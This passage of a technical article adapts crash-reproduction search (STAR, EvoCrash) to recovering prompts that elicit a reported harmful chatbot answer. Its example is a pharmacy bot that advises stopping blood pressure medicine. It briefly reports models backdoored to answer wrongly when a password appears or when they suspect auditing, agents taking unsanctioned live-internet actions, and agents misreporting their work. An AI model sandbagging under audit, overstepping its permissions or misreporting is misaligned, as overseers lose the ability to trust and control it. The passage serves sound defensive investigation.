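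STAR avoids this waste in two ways. First, it prunes the search by skipping any conditional block that can't change a variable, field or array in the current formula. Second, after a dead end such as branch A, it gets from the solver the smallest set of conditions that contradict each other, here just "a new `Color` is null". It then jumps to the nearest place where that could change, line 19. An ordinary search would instead go back to its most recent choice, the logging test, and try the other setting, which fails for the same reason.

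Pruning carries a small risk because it drops the condition that `m_logger` is not null. A test with logging on and no logger would crash at line 13 instead of line 20. Chen and Kim accept this risk and report that it caused no errors in their experiments.

STAR also calls the solver wherever branches meet to drop contradictory paths early. On the 31 crashes that STAR triggered, the three measures together cut the average number of paths from 694 to 19. The average time to compute a precondition fell from 59 seconds to about 3.

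The result so far covers only the first frame. To reproduce the second, STAR continues from line 88, where `redraw` calls `createColor`. Suppose this line passes `index - 1` as `colorID`. The condition `colorID` ≤ 0 then becomes `index` ≤ 1, and STAR carries it back to the start of `redraw`. It repeats this for each frame until it reaches the end of the trace or runs out of time.

### Composing method calls

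The fourth phase builds a test that satisfies the precondition. The solver can supply numbers, such as a `colorID` of 0. Objects are harder to build because fields such as `m_defaultColor` are private, so a test cannot set them directly. Java's reflection feature gets around this, but it can produce objects that the real program could never create, and it would not show a developer how the bad object came about. STAR therefore creates objects only through ordinary method calls.

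To choose the calls, STAR first runs symbolic execution forward through the program's methods, one at a time, and summarizes each path as a condition and an effect. For one path through `createColor`, the condition is that logging is off and `colorID` is above zero, and the effect is that the method returns an initialized `Color` with that number. STAR then plans backward from the required object.

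Chen and Kim give an example in which the test needs one map (a table of keys and values) that wraps another map with exactly one entry. STAR finds a constructor that wraps an existing map, so it now needs a map with one entry. It finds a method that adds an entry, so it needs an empty map, and a second constructor creates one. In forward order, the test creates an empty map, adds an entry and wraps the result. If the constructor of `ComponentImpl` leaves the default color unset, the test for `createColor` needs only two lines:

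```
ComponentImpl c = new ComponentImpl();
c.createColor(0);
```

This planning works well for crashes that need a particular series of calls. STAR reproduced ACC-104, the buffer crash that took EvoCrash around five minutes, in 4.6 seconds. But in a ten-crash pilot, EvoCrash's predecessor reproduced two crashes that STAR had missed (Soltani, Panichella and van Deursen, *Evolutionary Testing for Crash Reproduction*, 2016).

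### Triggering a crash and revealing its bug

Chen and Kim tested STAR on 52 crashes from three open-source Java projects: 12 from Apache Commons Collections, 21 from Ant and 19 from Log4j, a logging library. STAR had up to 100 seconds to compute each precondition. They ran two other tools on the same crashes. Randoop builds random sequences of method calls, and they gave it 1,000 seconds per crash and the names of the classes in the trace. BugRedux, like STAR, uses symbolic execution, but runs it forward.

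| Tool | Found a precondition | Triggered the crash | Useful reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 38 | 31 (59.6%) | 22 (42.3%) |
| Randoop | Does not compute them | 12 | 8 |
| BugRedux | 18 | 10 | 7 |

STAR took 12 seconds on average for the crashes it triggered. In seven more cases, it found a precondition but no working test. The comparison with BugRedux is a little uncertain, because the original BugRedux works on C programs and Chen and Kim rewrote it for Java. They also chose only crashes with a valid stack trace, a known fix and one of the three supported exceptions, so 59.6% is not an estimate for crashes in general.

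The last two columns differ because a test can produce the same error without exposing the same bug. Chen and Kim count a crash as triggered if the test throws the same type of exception at the same line. They count a reproduction as useful only if it reveals the bug that caused the original crash.

ANT-33446 is one of the nine crashes that STAR triggered without a useful result. It happened when a method called `encode` received null. STAR's test calls `encode(null)`, which gives the right exception at the right line, but `encode` was never meant to accept null, and the test doesn't show where the null came from. The actual mistake was in the fourth frame of the trace, three callers above `encode`.

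Reproducing more frames helps because the test then includes more of the code that might contain the mistake, but it isn't always enough. For LOG-40212, STAR's test ran the faulty method but did not show how the bad value could arise. In two other cases, the mistake was in a method that did not appear in the trace. The two-line test for `createColor` could have the same weakness. If the real program always calls a setup method first, and that method sometimes fails to set the default color, a test that skips the setup reaches line 20 but misses the bug.

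A reproduction can also reveal that a fix is incomplete, as STAR's did for bug ACC-411. The bug was in a method that inserts a batch of entries into an ordered map. The method moved the insertion point forward after every entry, even when the entry only replaced an old one. The developers fixed this by checking whether the map had returned an old value, and they treated null as no old value. But the old value could itself be null. STAR's test used null values and still crashed the patched program. After Chen and Kim reported this, the developers corrected the fix and added the test to their official test suite.

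Chen and Kim judged usefulness themselves by comparing each test with the developers' fix. They also wrote to developers about all 31 triggered crashes. Six replied, and three confirmed the test was useful. Another said the exception message alone made the bug easy to find.

Researchers now usually automate part of this judgment by running each test before and after the developers' fix. `encode(null)` would still crash after a fix in the fourth frame, so this check would reject STAR's test. Ahmed and Shinnar (2026), in *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, apply the same check, which they call fail-to-pass, to tests that language models write from 250 Java bug reports. Their system's tests passed the check for 43.6% of the reports with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.4% with GPT-5.2, both older models.

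The system has no access to the fix, so a language model uses the failed test's output to judge whether the test failed for the reason given in the report. If not, the model rewrites the test, up to ten times. The fail-to-pass check is slightly lenient for Java, since a test that doesn't compile on the old code counts as failing.

### Where STAR fails

STAR produced no useful reproduction for 30 crashes. The largest group depended on files, networks or other surroundings that STAR cannot change. The second largest, with 7 crashes, failed because of limits in the solver. The solver has no built-in support for text, so STAR represents a string as an array of characters. This is enough for comparing two strings or measuring their length, but not for complex patterns such as those that check whether a text is a valid date. Multiplying two unknowns also causes problems, as does floating-point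 arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers normally use for decimals. STAR replaces floating-point numbers with exact fractions, which may give slightly different results.

Path explosion, the best-known problem of symbolic execution, accounted for only 2 of the 30, which suggests that the stack trace and the pruning mostly work as Chen and Kim intended. To stay within its time budget, STAR also went through each loop at most once in the evaluation and followed calls at most ten levels deep. Raising these limits made no noticeable difference, but with the original limits STAR would miss a crash that needs five passes through a loop.

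Other symbolic execution tools share these difficulties. Bailey and Nicholas's 2025 survey still lists path explosion, constraints that are hard to solve, the environment, floating-point numbers and parallel execution as open challenges. One common workaround is to run the program on real values alongside symbolic ones. In an example from *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*, the solver cannot handle the condition *x* = *y*² mod 50. If the current run has *y* = 7, the tool substitutes that value and gets *x* = 49, which the solver can handle. However, the tool may then miss paths that need a different *y*.

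Researchers have also begun to use language models for this reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tests them as an alternative to solvers. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025), a model writes the preconditions, working backward as STAR does, but nothing formally verifies each step. The lack of verification may matter less for crash reproduction, because anyone can run the finished test. If it doesn't crash, some step in the reasoning was wrong, although the test won't show which one.

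### What the method assumes

STAR depends on five conditions, and most ordinary Java crashes meet them.

1. The tool can read the code. Every step backward uses the exact meaning of an instruction. If part of the program is unavailable, the tool has no rule for carrying a condition through it.

2. The failure has a precise condition. "`createdColor` is null" is either true or false. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, point out that a crash breaks a rule of the programming language, so the computer can detect it without knowing what the programmer intended. A function that picks out odd numbers when the task asked for even ones breaks no such rule. Somebody has to supply the right answer before anyone can call the result a failure.

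3. The location of the failure is known. STAR starts at line 20 and goes up. A crash often occurs close to the mistake, whereas a wrong answer appears only after the bad value has traveled through the rest of the program. The error message from a failed check then names the line that made the check, wherever the mistake is. Adnan and Kuhn found that wrong answers made up between 79% and 100% of the failures that remained after four older language models had repeatedly tried to repair their own code.

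4. The solver can handle every operation on the path. A single unsupported operation can block an otherwise simple path. Neural networks consist largely of floating-point arithmetic, so symbolic methods for them need different solvers or approximations.

5. The same input gives the same result. Chen and Kim designed STAR for deterministic crashes in programs that do one thing at a time, so a single run shows whether a test works. For a rare chance failure such as the pharmacy chatbot's advice, a single run would not settle that.

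## Turning a report of a harmful output into a search target

EvoCrash and STAR both start from a stack trace. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice doesn't produce a stack trace, so investigators have to define the search target themselves. They need to establish which parts of the model's context they know, and they need a check that distinguishes the reported failure from ordinary answers.

### How much of the context survives

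Besides the system prompt, the context can hold other text that users never see, such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and, in chatbots with a memory feature, notes from earlier conversations. Field reports vary widely in how much of the context they preserve.

| Evidence | Known | To be searched for or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Full log with model version and settings | The whole context | Nothing, though chance still affects the answer |
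| Shared transcript | All visible turns | System prompt, memory, retrieved documents, tool outputs and usually the exact model version |
| Screenshot of the last turns | A few messages, including the failure | Everything a transcript lacks, plus the earlier turns |
| Press story | The gist of the failure, the product and a rough date | Nearly all of the wording |

With a full log, investigators can rerun the model on exactly the same context, provided the company still has that version of the model. A shared transcript may omit part of the context even if it looks complete. For example, two users with identical transcripts may have had different contexts if the chatbot had stored different notes about them.

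Screenshots are much shorter. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, from images that users had posted on Reddit. The 2,123 conversations in the final set average seven messages and 378 characters, or roughly 110 tokens. Some contain no messages from the user. Ren and colleagues had to infer who was speaking from the side of the screen each message appeared on.

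Press stories also contain mistakes. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) corrected 76 of 253 incident records, usually by changing a number, a date or a model name. They gave neutral default values to details that the reports left out.

### What reporting forms collect

A good form could prevent some of these gaps. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security agencies and public databases. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location. The channel matters because the same model may have a different system prompt on the company's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name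 or leave the other details to a free-text box.

Longpre and colleagues built a form, FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several developers and databases. It has six required fields: the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. The fields most useful for reproduction are optional. They include the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it occurs and a session identifier. The identifier is probably the most valuable, because the developer can use it to look up the full log without asking the user to reconstruct anything. Longpre and colleagues kept the required part short because people who report flaws want simple forms, although the companies that receive the reports want detail.

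The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, is useful for reproduction mainly as an index to better evidence. Its entry *Incident 1633* concerns AI agents that took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The entry lists the date, the alleged developers and deployers, the people affected and the systems involved. It has no fields for prompts or sampling settings, but it links to four reports, including one from the institute.

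### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but they don't have to contain the full context. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A company could therefore probably comply with logs that contain too little detail to reproduce a conversation.

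Providers must keep these logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control, according to Article 19 as published by the law firm activeMind.legal. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can override this requirement.

The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act started on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duty may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

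The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that can't reproduce the failure in that time can send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This helps with reproduction because a change to the system prompt could remove the only setup in which the failure occurs.

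The pharmacy's support chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, but the company that supplies its model may have a separate duty. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable ones) must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The term covers events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, but not ordinary bad advice.

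### Evidence that privacy rules remove

Data protection law still applies to personal data handled under the AI Act (amended text compiled by Osborne Clarke, 2026). The pharmacy therefore has good reason to delete its customers' conversations quickly. If it deletes them after thirty days and the customer complains in the sixth week, only the screenshot remains. The customer may also have asked the pharmacy to erase the conversation. If the law allows, a company can preserve a conversation as soon as somebody reports it, but this doesn't help when the report arrives after the conversation has been deleted.

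Longpre and colleagues point out that possessing or submitting sexual images of children may be a crime, even to report that a model generated them. FLARE-AI doesn't accept such reports and directs the user to the proper authorities.

### Three kinds of failure check

The simplest failure check searches the output for a fixed text. This is reliable when the failure is itself a fixed text, such as a leaked password, but it works badly for advice. A search for "stop taking" would flag "do not stop taking your tablets" and miss "I would leave the tablets out for now". *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used both a text-matching detector and a judge model. The detector labeled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones, while the judge agreed closely with people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is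 the agreement expected by chance).

For agents, a rule can inspect the final state of files or accounts. If the pharmacy's chatbot could cancel repeat prescriptions, the rule would search the prescription database for cancellations that nobody had requested. Wang and colleagues use code for such checks because agents sometimes misreport what they have done. Such a rule makes few errors about the things it inspects, but it misses harm that leaves no lasting change in them, such as giving bad advice, reading a private file, or deleting a record and then restoring it.

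The remaining option is a judge model, which reads the output and returns a verdict or a score. If it returns a score, the investigator also chooses a threshold, and a higher one normally gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

Judges' error rates vary a lot. In *SARSteer* (2025), people labeled 500 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies (14%) and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones (2%). In *AICompanionBench*, Ren and colleagues tried 20 models as judges, which wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of harmless conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9% and GPT-5.4 flagged 26%. These rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday conversations, because several smaller models had already flagged each of the harmless conversations as unsafe.

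In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar acting as judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar missed between 5 and 20 violations for every false alarm. Fanar's safety filter also often refused to judge the harmful cases, so an investigator should count a refusal as a missing verdict, not as "safe".

A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence. Advice about medicines seems closer to financial advice, so the pharmacy should measure its judge's errors on pharmacist-labeled answers from its own kind of conversation, including near misses such as correct advice to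 skip a single dose.

### Why rare failures need very accurate checks

Suppose the judge catches every real failure and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless answers, which is better than any of the 20 judges performed on Ren and colleagues' difficult conversations. If the pharmacy generates 100,000 answers from a context with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, about 10 will contain the dangerous advice, and the judge will flag them all. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless answers, or about 100 false hits for each true one.

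In general, if *p* is the elicitation probability, *s* the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged answer is a real failure is

P(real | flagged) = *s* · *p* / (*s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*))

Here this comes to about 1%. A person could read the 1,010 flagged answers in a little over eight hours, at half a minute each, so the problem is manageable at this scale. With ten million answers, reading the flagged ones would take about 100 working days.

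A second judge could reduce the number of false hits. If it also had a 1% false alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, only about 10 false hits would remain beside the 10 real ones. But judges' mistakes are often related. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that for some kinds of request, several judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

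Another option is to correct for the judge's errors statistically. If the judge flags a share *q* of all answers, then *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more careful method that also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. These corrections work well for common failures, but rare ones require a very precise estimate of *f*. In the pharmacy's case, *q* is about 1.01%. If the staff believed that *f* was 1.1% instead of 1%, the formula would give a negative probability. Measuring *f* with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, which is half of *p*, would take about four million correctly labeled harmless answers.

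The difficulty mostly disappears once a search finds a context in which the failure is common. If the context elicits the failure 20% of the time, 100 runs give about 20 real failures and, with the same judge, fewer than one false hit.

The judge's errors can also mislead the search while it is running, because the search favors candidates that the judge flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged during tests designed to provoke harmful answers. Human labelers found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful outputs from the harmless ones, and changing their thresholds didn't fix this. Those judges are older, specialized models, so a current general-purpose model might do better, but people should still read at least some of the flagged answers.

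### When two reports describe the same failure

A company with many users will get many reports, and it should not start a separate search for each. Crash-reporting services have the same problem on a larger scale. Large ones may receive millions of reports a day, which they group by stack trace (Cui, Peinado and colleagues, 2016, *RETracer*). Ubuntu, for example, compares the top five functions in the trace.

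Grouping crashes by their traces often goes wrong because one bug can produce very different traces. Microsoft's older tool assigned each crash to one function, normally the top one in the trace, and grouped crashes by that function. Cui and colleagues checked 140 bugs that developers had already fixed and found that the tool had picked the wrong function for 73 of them. Their replacement, RETracer, follows the bad value backward through the saved memory to the function where it first appeared, and it picked the wrong function for only 22 of the 140.

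Grouping harmful outputs by their wording would be like grouping crashes by the top function on the call stack, since both methods use only the place where the problem surfaced. Suppose the chatbot also tells a second customer of the pharmacy to stop a blood pressure medicine, but after the software has looked up an outdated leaflet. The two answers might be nearly identical and still need different fixes. A single fault can also produce very different outputs. If the chatbot loses track of its instructions in long conversations, it might give one customer dangerous advice and promise another a refund that doesn't exist.

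The AI Incident Database treats an event as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. This definition suits an archive, but investigators usually can't apply it when a report arrives because they don't yet know the cause. Requiring the same system can also mean that a failure shared by several companies' models is treated as separate incidents.

A more practical approach is to group two reports provisionally if they concern the same deployed system and the same failure check accepts both outputs. Once investigators find a change that stops one failure, such as removing the outdated leaflet, they can test whether it also stops the other. If it does, the two reports probably belong together. Cui and colleagues similarly accept that a group of crash reports can be useful before anyone has found the root cause, as long as it keeps the same bug's reports together.

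### The target for the pharmacy chatbot

Suppose the pharmacy has deleted the log and has only the screenshot. The last of the screenshot's three messages is the dangerous advice, so the staff know only two of the messages the model read before giving it. They can still write a fairly precise target.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| System | The chatbot as it ran on that day, with the same model version, system prompt, sampling settings and document collection |
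| Fixed text | The two messages before the advice, copied exactly |
| To be searched for | About thirty-seven earlier messages on a delayed delivery, a billing error and some dizziness, plus any documents the software looked up |
| Not allowed | Messages that ask the chatbot to recommend stopping a medicine, or that report a doctor's instruction to stop |
| Failure check | The answer tells the customer to stop or skip a prescribed blood pressure medicine and does not tell them to speak to a doctor or pharmacist first; a judge model screens the answers and a pharmacist confirms each hit |
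| Result to report | The number of confirmed failures and the number of runs, from new runs made after the search has ended |

The failure check counts hedged advice such as "perhaps stop the tablets for a few days" as a failure, but not "ask your doctor whether to stop". The list of forbidden messages excludes customer messages that tell the chatbot what to answer. Such a message would meet the failure check but reveal nothing about the original failure, just as STAR's `encode(null)` test produced the right error but revealed nothing about the bug.

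The pharmacy can recover the system prompt and the documents from its own records, if it keeps old versions. It may need the AI company's help to identify the model version. If the company has retired that version, the staff can only run the search on its successor, and finding nothing there would not show that the customer's report was wrong.

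## Searching for prompts that bring the output back

The pharmacy's staff now know to search for about thirty-seven missing messages that lead the chatbot to the reported advice. EvoCrash would do this by trying many candidates and breeding new ones from those that came closest to producing that advice. No published system appears to apply EvoCrash or STAR directly to a language model. The most similar work is probably the evolutionary prompt search in *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), which cites no research on crash reproduction. A version of EvoCrash for conversations is therefore still hypothetical, although researchers have tested most of its parts separately.

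### From tests to conversations

The chatbot search uses lists of messages as candidates, where EvoCrash uses lists of statements. Every candidate ends with the two messages that come before the advice in the screenshot. The search isn't allowed to change them, just as EvoCrash keeps at least one crash method in every test. About nineteen of the missing messages are the customer's and eighteen are the chatbot's.

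It is not obvious whether the search or the chatbot should write the chatbot's eighteen messages. If the search writes them, it might build a conversation that the real chatbot would never have. (STAR avoids a similar risk by creating objects only through ordinary method calls.) If the chatbot writes new ones in every run, a generation of 50 candidates with 20 runs each would take about 19,000 replies, and each run of the same candidate would have a different context. A reasonable compromise is to let the chatbot write its eighteen messages once per candidate and sample only the final answer 20 times, which takes about 1,900 replies.

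Some of the first population can come from the customer's report, with a language model writing conversations about a late delivery, a billing error and dizziness. The rest can come from ordinary traffic, if data protection law lets the pharmacy reuse conversations it still holds. *Search-based Crash Reproduction using Behavioral Model Seeding* distinguishes two ways of reusing existing tests. Cloning copies a whole test into the first population, and carving takes only one object and the calls made on it. For the chatbot, cloning would copy a whole old conversation, while carving might take just the eight messages in which a customer disputes a bill.

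Ordinary traffic can also misdirect the search. In the same study, seeding from existing tests reproduced fewer crashes than no seeding at all. According to the paper, tests that never exercise the faulty behavior may steer the search away from it. Behavioral model seeding, which recombines observed calls into new sequences, did better, and reproduced at least once nine crashes that the unseeded search never reproduced. This suggests that the pharmacy should recombine parts of old conversations into new candidate prompts rather than reuse the conversations whole, since nothing went wrong in most of them.

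Crossover swaps the tails of two conversations, so the customer in the new one may mention "the refund you promised" when nobody has promised one. EvoCrash repairs such gaps in Java tests by inserting the missing statements, and a language model can repair a conversation by adding the promise or rewriting the reference. To mutate a conversation, the language model rewords, deletes or inserts a message. Rewording matters more here than in Java, since even an innocuous change can shift the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

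Graham and colleagues tested a language model in roughly this role. Their basic search replaces one token at a time and often gets stuck, because an improvement may require changing several words together. In one variant, they had GPT-4o rewrite the current candidates more naturally every 50 rounds, then continued the search. In another, they kept the words that contributed most to the score, along with some random ones, and had a second model fill in the rest. The pharmacy's problem is similar, because part of the text is also fixed. Both variants gave useful but modest gains on tasks that asked for natural text to which a chosen internal feature of a model responds strongly. The first beat the basic search 57% of the time and lost 38%, and the second won 60% and lost 37%.

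### A fitness function for answers

EvoCrash's three distances have fairly natural counterparts, each between 0 and 1:

- *d*_sit is the share of the reported circumstances that the conversation lacks. The pharmacy has four: a late delivery, a billing error, dizziness, and a length of about forty messages.
- *d*_harm is the share of runs in which the failure check finds no failure.
- *d*_text measures how far the answer's wording is from the advice in the screenshot, averaged over the runs.

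With EvoCrash's weights, the score of a candidate *c* is

*f*(*c*) = 3 · *d*_sit + 2 · *d*_harm + *d*_text

and lower is again better. Here are three invented candidates, each run 20 times. The last column shows what happens if wording gets the largest weight.

| Candidate | *d*_sit | *d*_harm | *d*_text | Weights 3, 2, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a short conversation without dizziness; the chatbot always refers the customer to a pharmacist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
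| B: all four circumstances; the chatbot always answers "do not stop taking your tablets" | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| C: all four circumstances; in 4 of 20 runs, the chatbot suggests leaving out the tablets for a few days | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Only candidate C ever produces the failure. If wording has the largest weight, B ranks first, because its safe answer shares nearly all its words with the dangerous one. Even with EvoCrash's weights, C leads by only 0.1 and would fall behind B with two fewer hits in 20 runs.

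A possible remedy comes from the later version of EvoCrash's formula, which gives a test the maximum trace penalty unless the test throws the right exception. The pharmacy could similarly set *d*_text to 1 for every run that passes as harmless. B would then score 3.0. If C's four hits each have a text distance of 0.5, C would score 2.5, and it would still score better than B with only two hits. Chance still makes every score unreliable, so comparing candidates takes many more runs than it does in Java.

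The stopping rule has to change too. Stopping only at a score of zero would require the chatbot to give the same advice, word for word, in every run. The staff could stop when a candidate prompt produces the harmful advice in, say, a fifth of its runs, and then measure the rate again in new runs.

### What the search can measure

Early in the search, there may be no hits. Suppose one candidate produces the advice once in ten million runs and another once in 10,000. The second is a thousand times better, but after 20 runs each, both will almost certainly have zero hits. A yes/no check scores them the same, so the search moves at random. EvoCrash had the same difficulty with the buffer crash, ACC-104, once its tests had reached the right line.

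If the model's weights are open, or the service reveals token probabilities, the search can do much better. It can take the reported answer *y*, made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and compute how likely the model is to write it after the input *x*:

log P(*y* | *x*) = Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

This needs no sampling, and it can distinguish a probability of one in ten million from one in 10,000. However, it measures the probability of only one exact wording. If an answer has thirty tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a billion, even if the model often gives the same advice in other words. The number is useful for comparing candidates but is a poor estimate of how often the failure occurs.

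Jones, Dragan and colleagues made this substitution early on, in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023). They looked for a prompt *x* that makes a model produce a given output *y* when it always picks the most likely token. A prompt either does this or doesn't, so they searched for a high log P(*y* | *x*) instead. A prompt is certain to work if P(*y* | *x*) is above one half, because every token of the output must then have a probability above one half and so be the most likely.

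The ARCA algorithm improves a prompt one token at a time. It ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible replacement using gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the score. It then computes the exact score for the highest-ranked few and keeps the one that scores best. With senators' names as the target outputs, ARCA found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completes "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott". It also found that GPT-2 completes "Russia USPS chairman", which a user is unlikely to type, with "Ed Markey".

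The pharmacy rents its model and may see only the text of the answers. In that case, its search would have to rely on scores from a judge model. If the judge rates "you could perhaps skip a dose" halfway between safe and dangerous, that score gives the search some direction before the first real failure.

An experiment in ContextBench shows how much a search depends on a signal that it is getting closer. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to science questions whenever a secret password appeared in the prompt, then tried to recover the password from the models' behavior alone. Their search found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never found one of two or three tokens. Half of a password had no effect on the model, so the search couldn't tell a partly correct guess from a wrong one.

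Another of their models gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that somebody was auditing it. The ordinary search never found a matching prompt. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, to recognize the trigger, and searched for text that raised the probe's score. Nearly all the resulting prompts produced the wrong answers. But they had trained the probe on examples of the trigger, which someone with only a field report doesn't have.

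Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, uses a different method for rare behaviors. In a talk, Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a "propensity bound", or PRBO, which gives a smoother signal by sampling from a second model, called the proposal model. The general idea behind such bounds is fairly simple. Let the proposal model *q* write only answers *o* that show the failure. The elicitation probability *p*(*x*) then satisfies

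log *p*(*x*) ≥ E[log P(*o* | *x*) − log *q*(*o*)], with *o* sampled from *q*

Suppose *q* produces two dangerous answers equally often, and the chatbot would give them with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. The true elicitation probability is at least 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, and the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁷. If a rewording makes both answers ten times as likely, the bound rises tenfold, even though neither answer would turn up in any practical number of runs. The method needs the target model's token probabilities. Transluce used it on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page.

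### Which input probably caused the report

A search that only maximizes P(*y* | *x*) finds the input that produces the answer most reliably. The investigator also wants to know which input the customer actually gave. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an input given the reported output is

P(*x* | *y*) ∝ P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*)

where P(*x*) is the probability that a customer would write *x* in the first place. Compare a meaningless string that almost forces the output with an ordinary message that rarely leads to it:

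| Input | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless string | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Ordinary message | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

The string is 9,000 times as effective, but the ordinary message is about 10²⁴ times as likely to be behind the report.

Any exact text has a low probability, especially a conversation of thirty-seven messages, so in practice it makes more sense to compare groups of conversations. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 conversations a customer mentions dizziness after a long complaint, and that the chatbot gives the dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 of those. Suppose also that in one of every ten million conversations a customer pastes in a garbled leaflet, and that the advice then follows 20% of the time. Multiplying gives 10⁻⁷ for the long complaint and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the leaflet, so the complaint is five times as likely to be the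 source.

The garbled leaflet would still be more convenient for testing a fix, because it produces the failure in one run out of five. But the two contexts may fail for different reasons, and a fix for the leaflet might not help customers with long complaints. If they can, the staff should keep an example of each.

Because P(*x*) is hard to estimate, prompt searches usually replace it with fluency, meaning the probability a language model assigns to the text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, which Graham and colleagues later extended. This search looks for prompts with the best trade-offs between fluency and effect on the target, much as Soltani's later version of EvoCrash kept its three distances separate. Favoring fluency filters out most gibberish, but a fluent message can still be one that no pharmacy customer would send. Schwettmann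 says that Transluce's searches find situations that might elicit a behavior but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring behavior on real user data, where available, or building realistic simulated users. The pharmacy has real user data, so it can count how many of its conversations mention dizziness or a billing error.

### Models that learn to work backward

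ARCA and EvoCrash start from scratch for every target. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead train an "investigator" model that reads a desired output and writes prompts for it. Their test on web text had three stages:

1. They took a million passages of web text, let the target model, Llama-3.1 8B, continue each one, and trained the investigator to write the passage when given the continuation. Answering a prompt is much easier than guessing it from the answer, so the examples were cheap to make.
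2. For each of 25,000 target texts, the investigator wrote several prompts. Li and colleagues compared these in pairs by log P(*y* | *x*) and trained the investigator to prefer the winners.
3. They repeated the second stage three more times, penalizing the kinds of prompt that earlier rounds had already found.

The second stage made the prompts more effective but cut their entropy, a measure of variety, by more than half. The investigator had mostly learned to produce requests for the target to repeat the text. The pharmacy's list of forbidden messages excludes such prompts. Li and colleagues' third stage discourages them, which restores variety.

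Their training objective connects directly to Bayes' rule. The investigator tries to maximize

E[log P(*y* | *x*)] + β₁ · H + β₂ · E[log P(*x*)]

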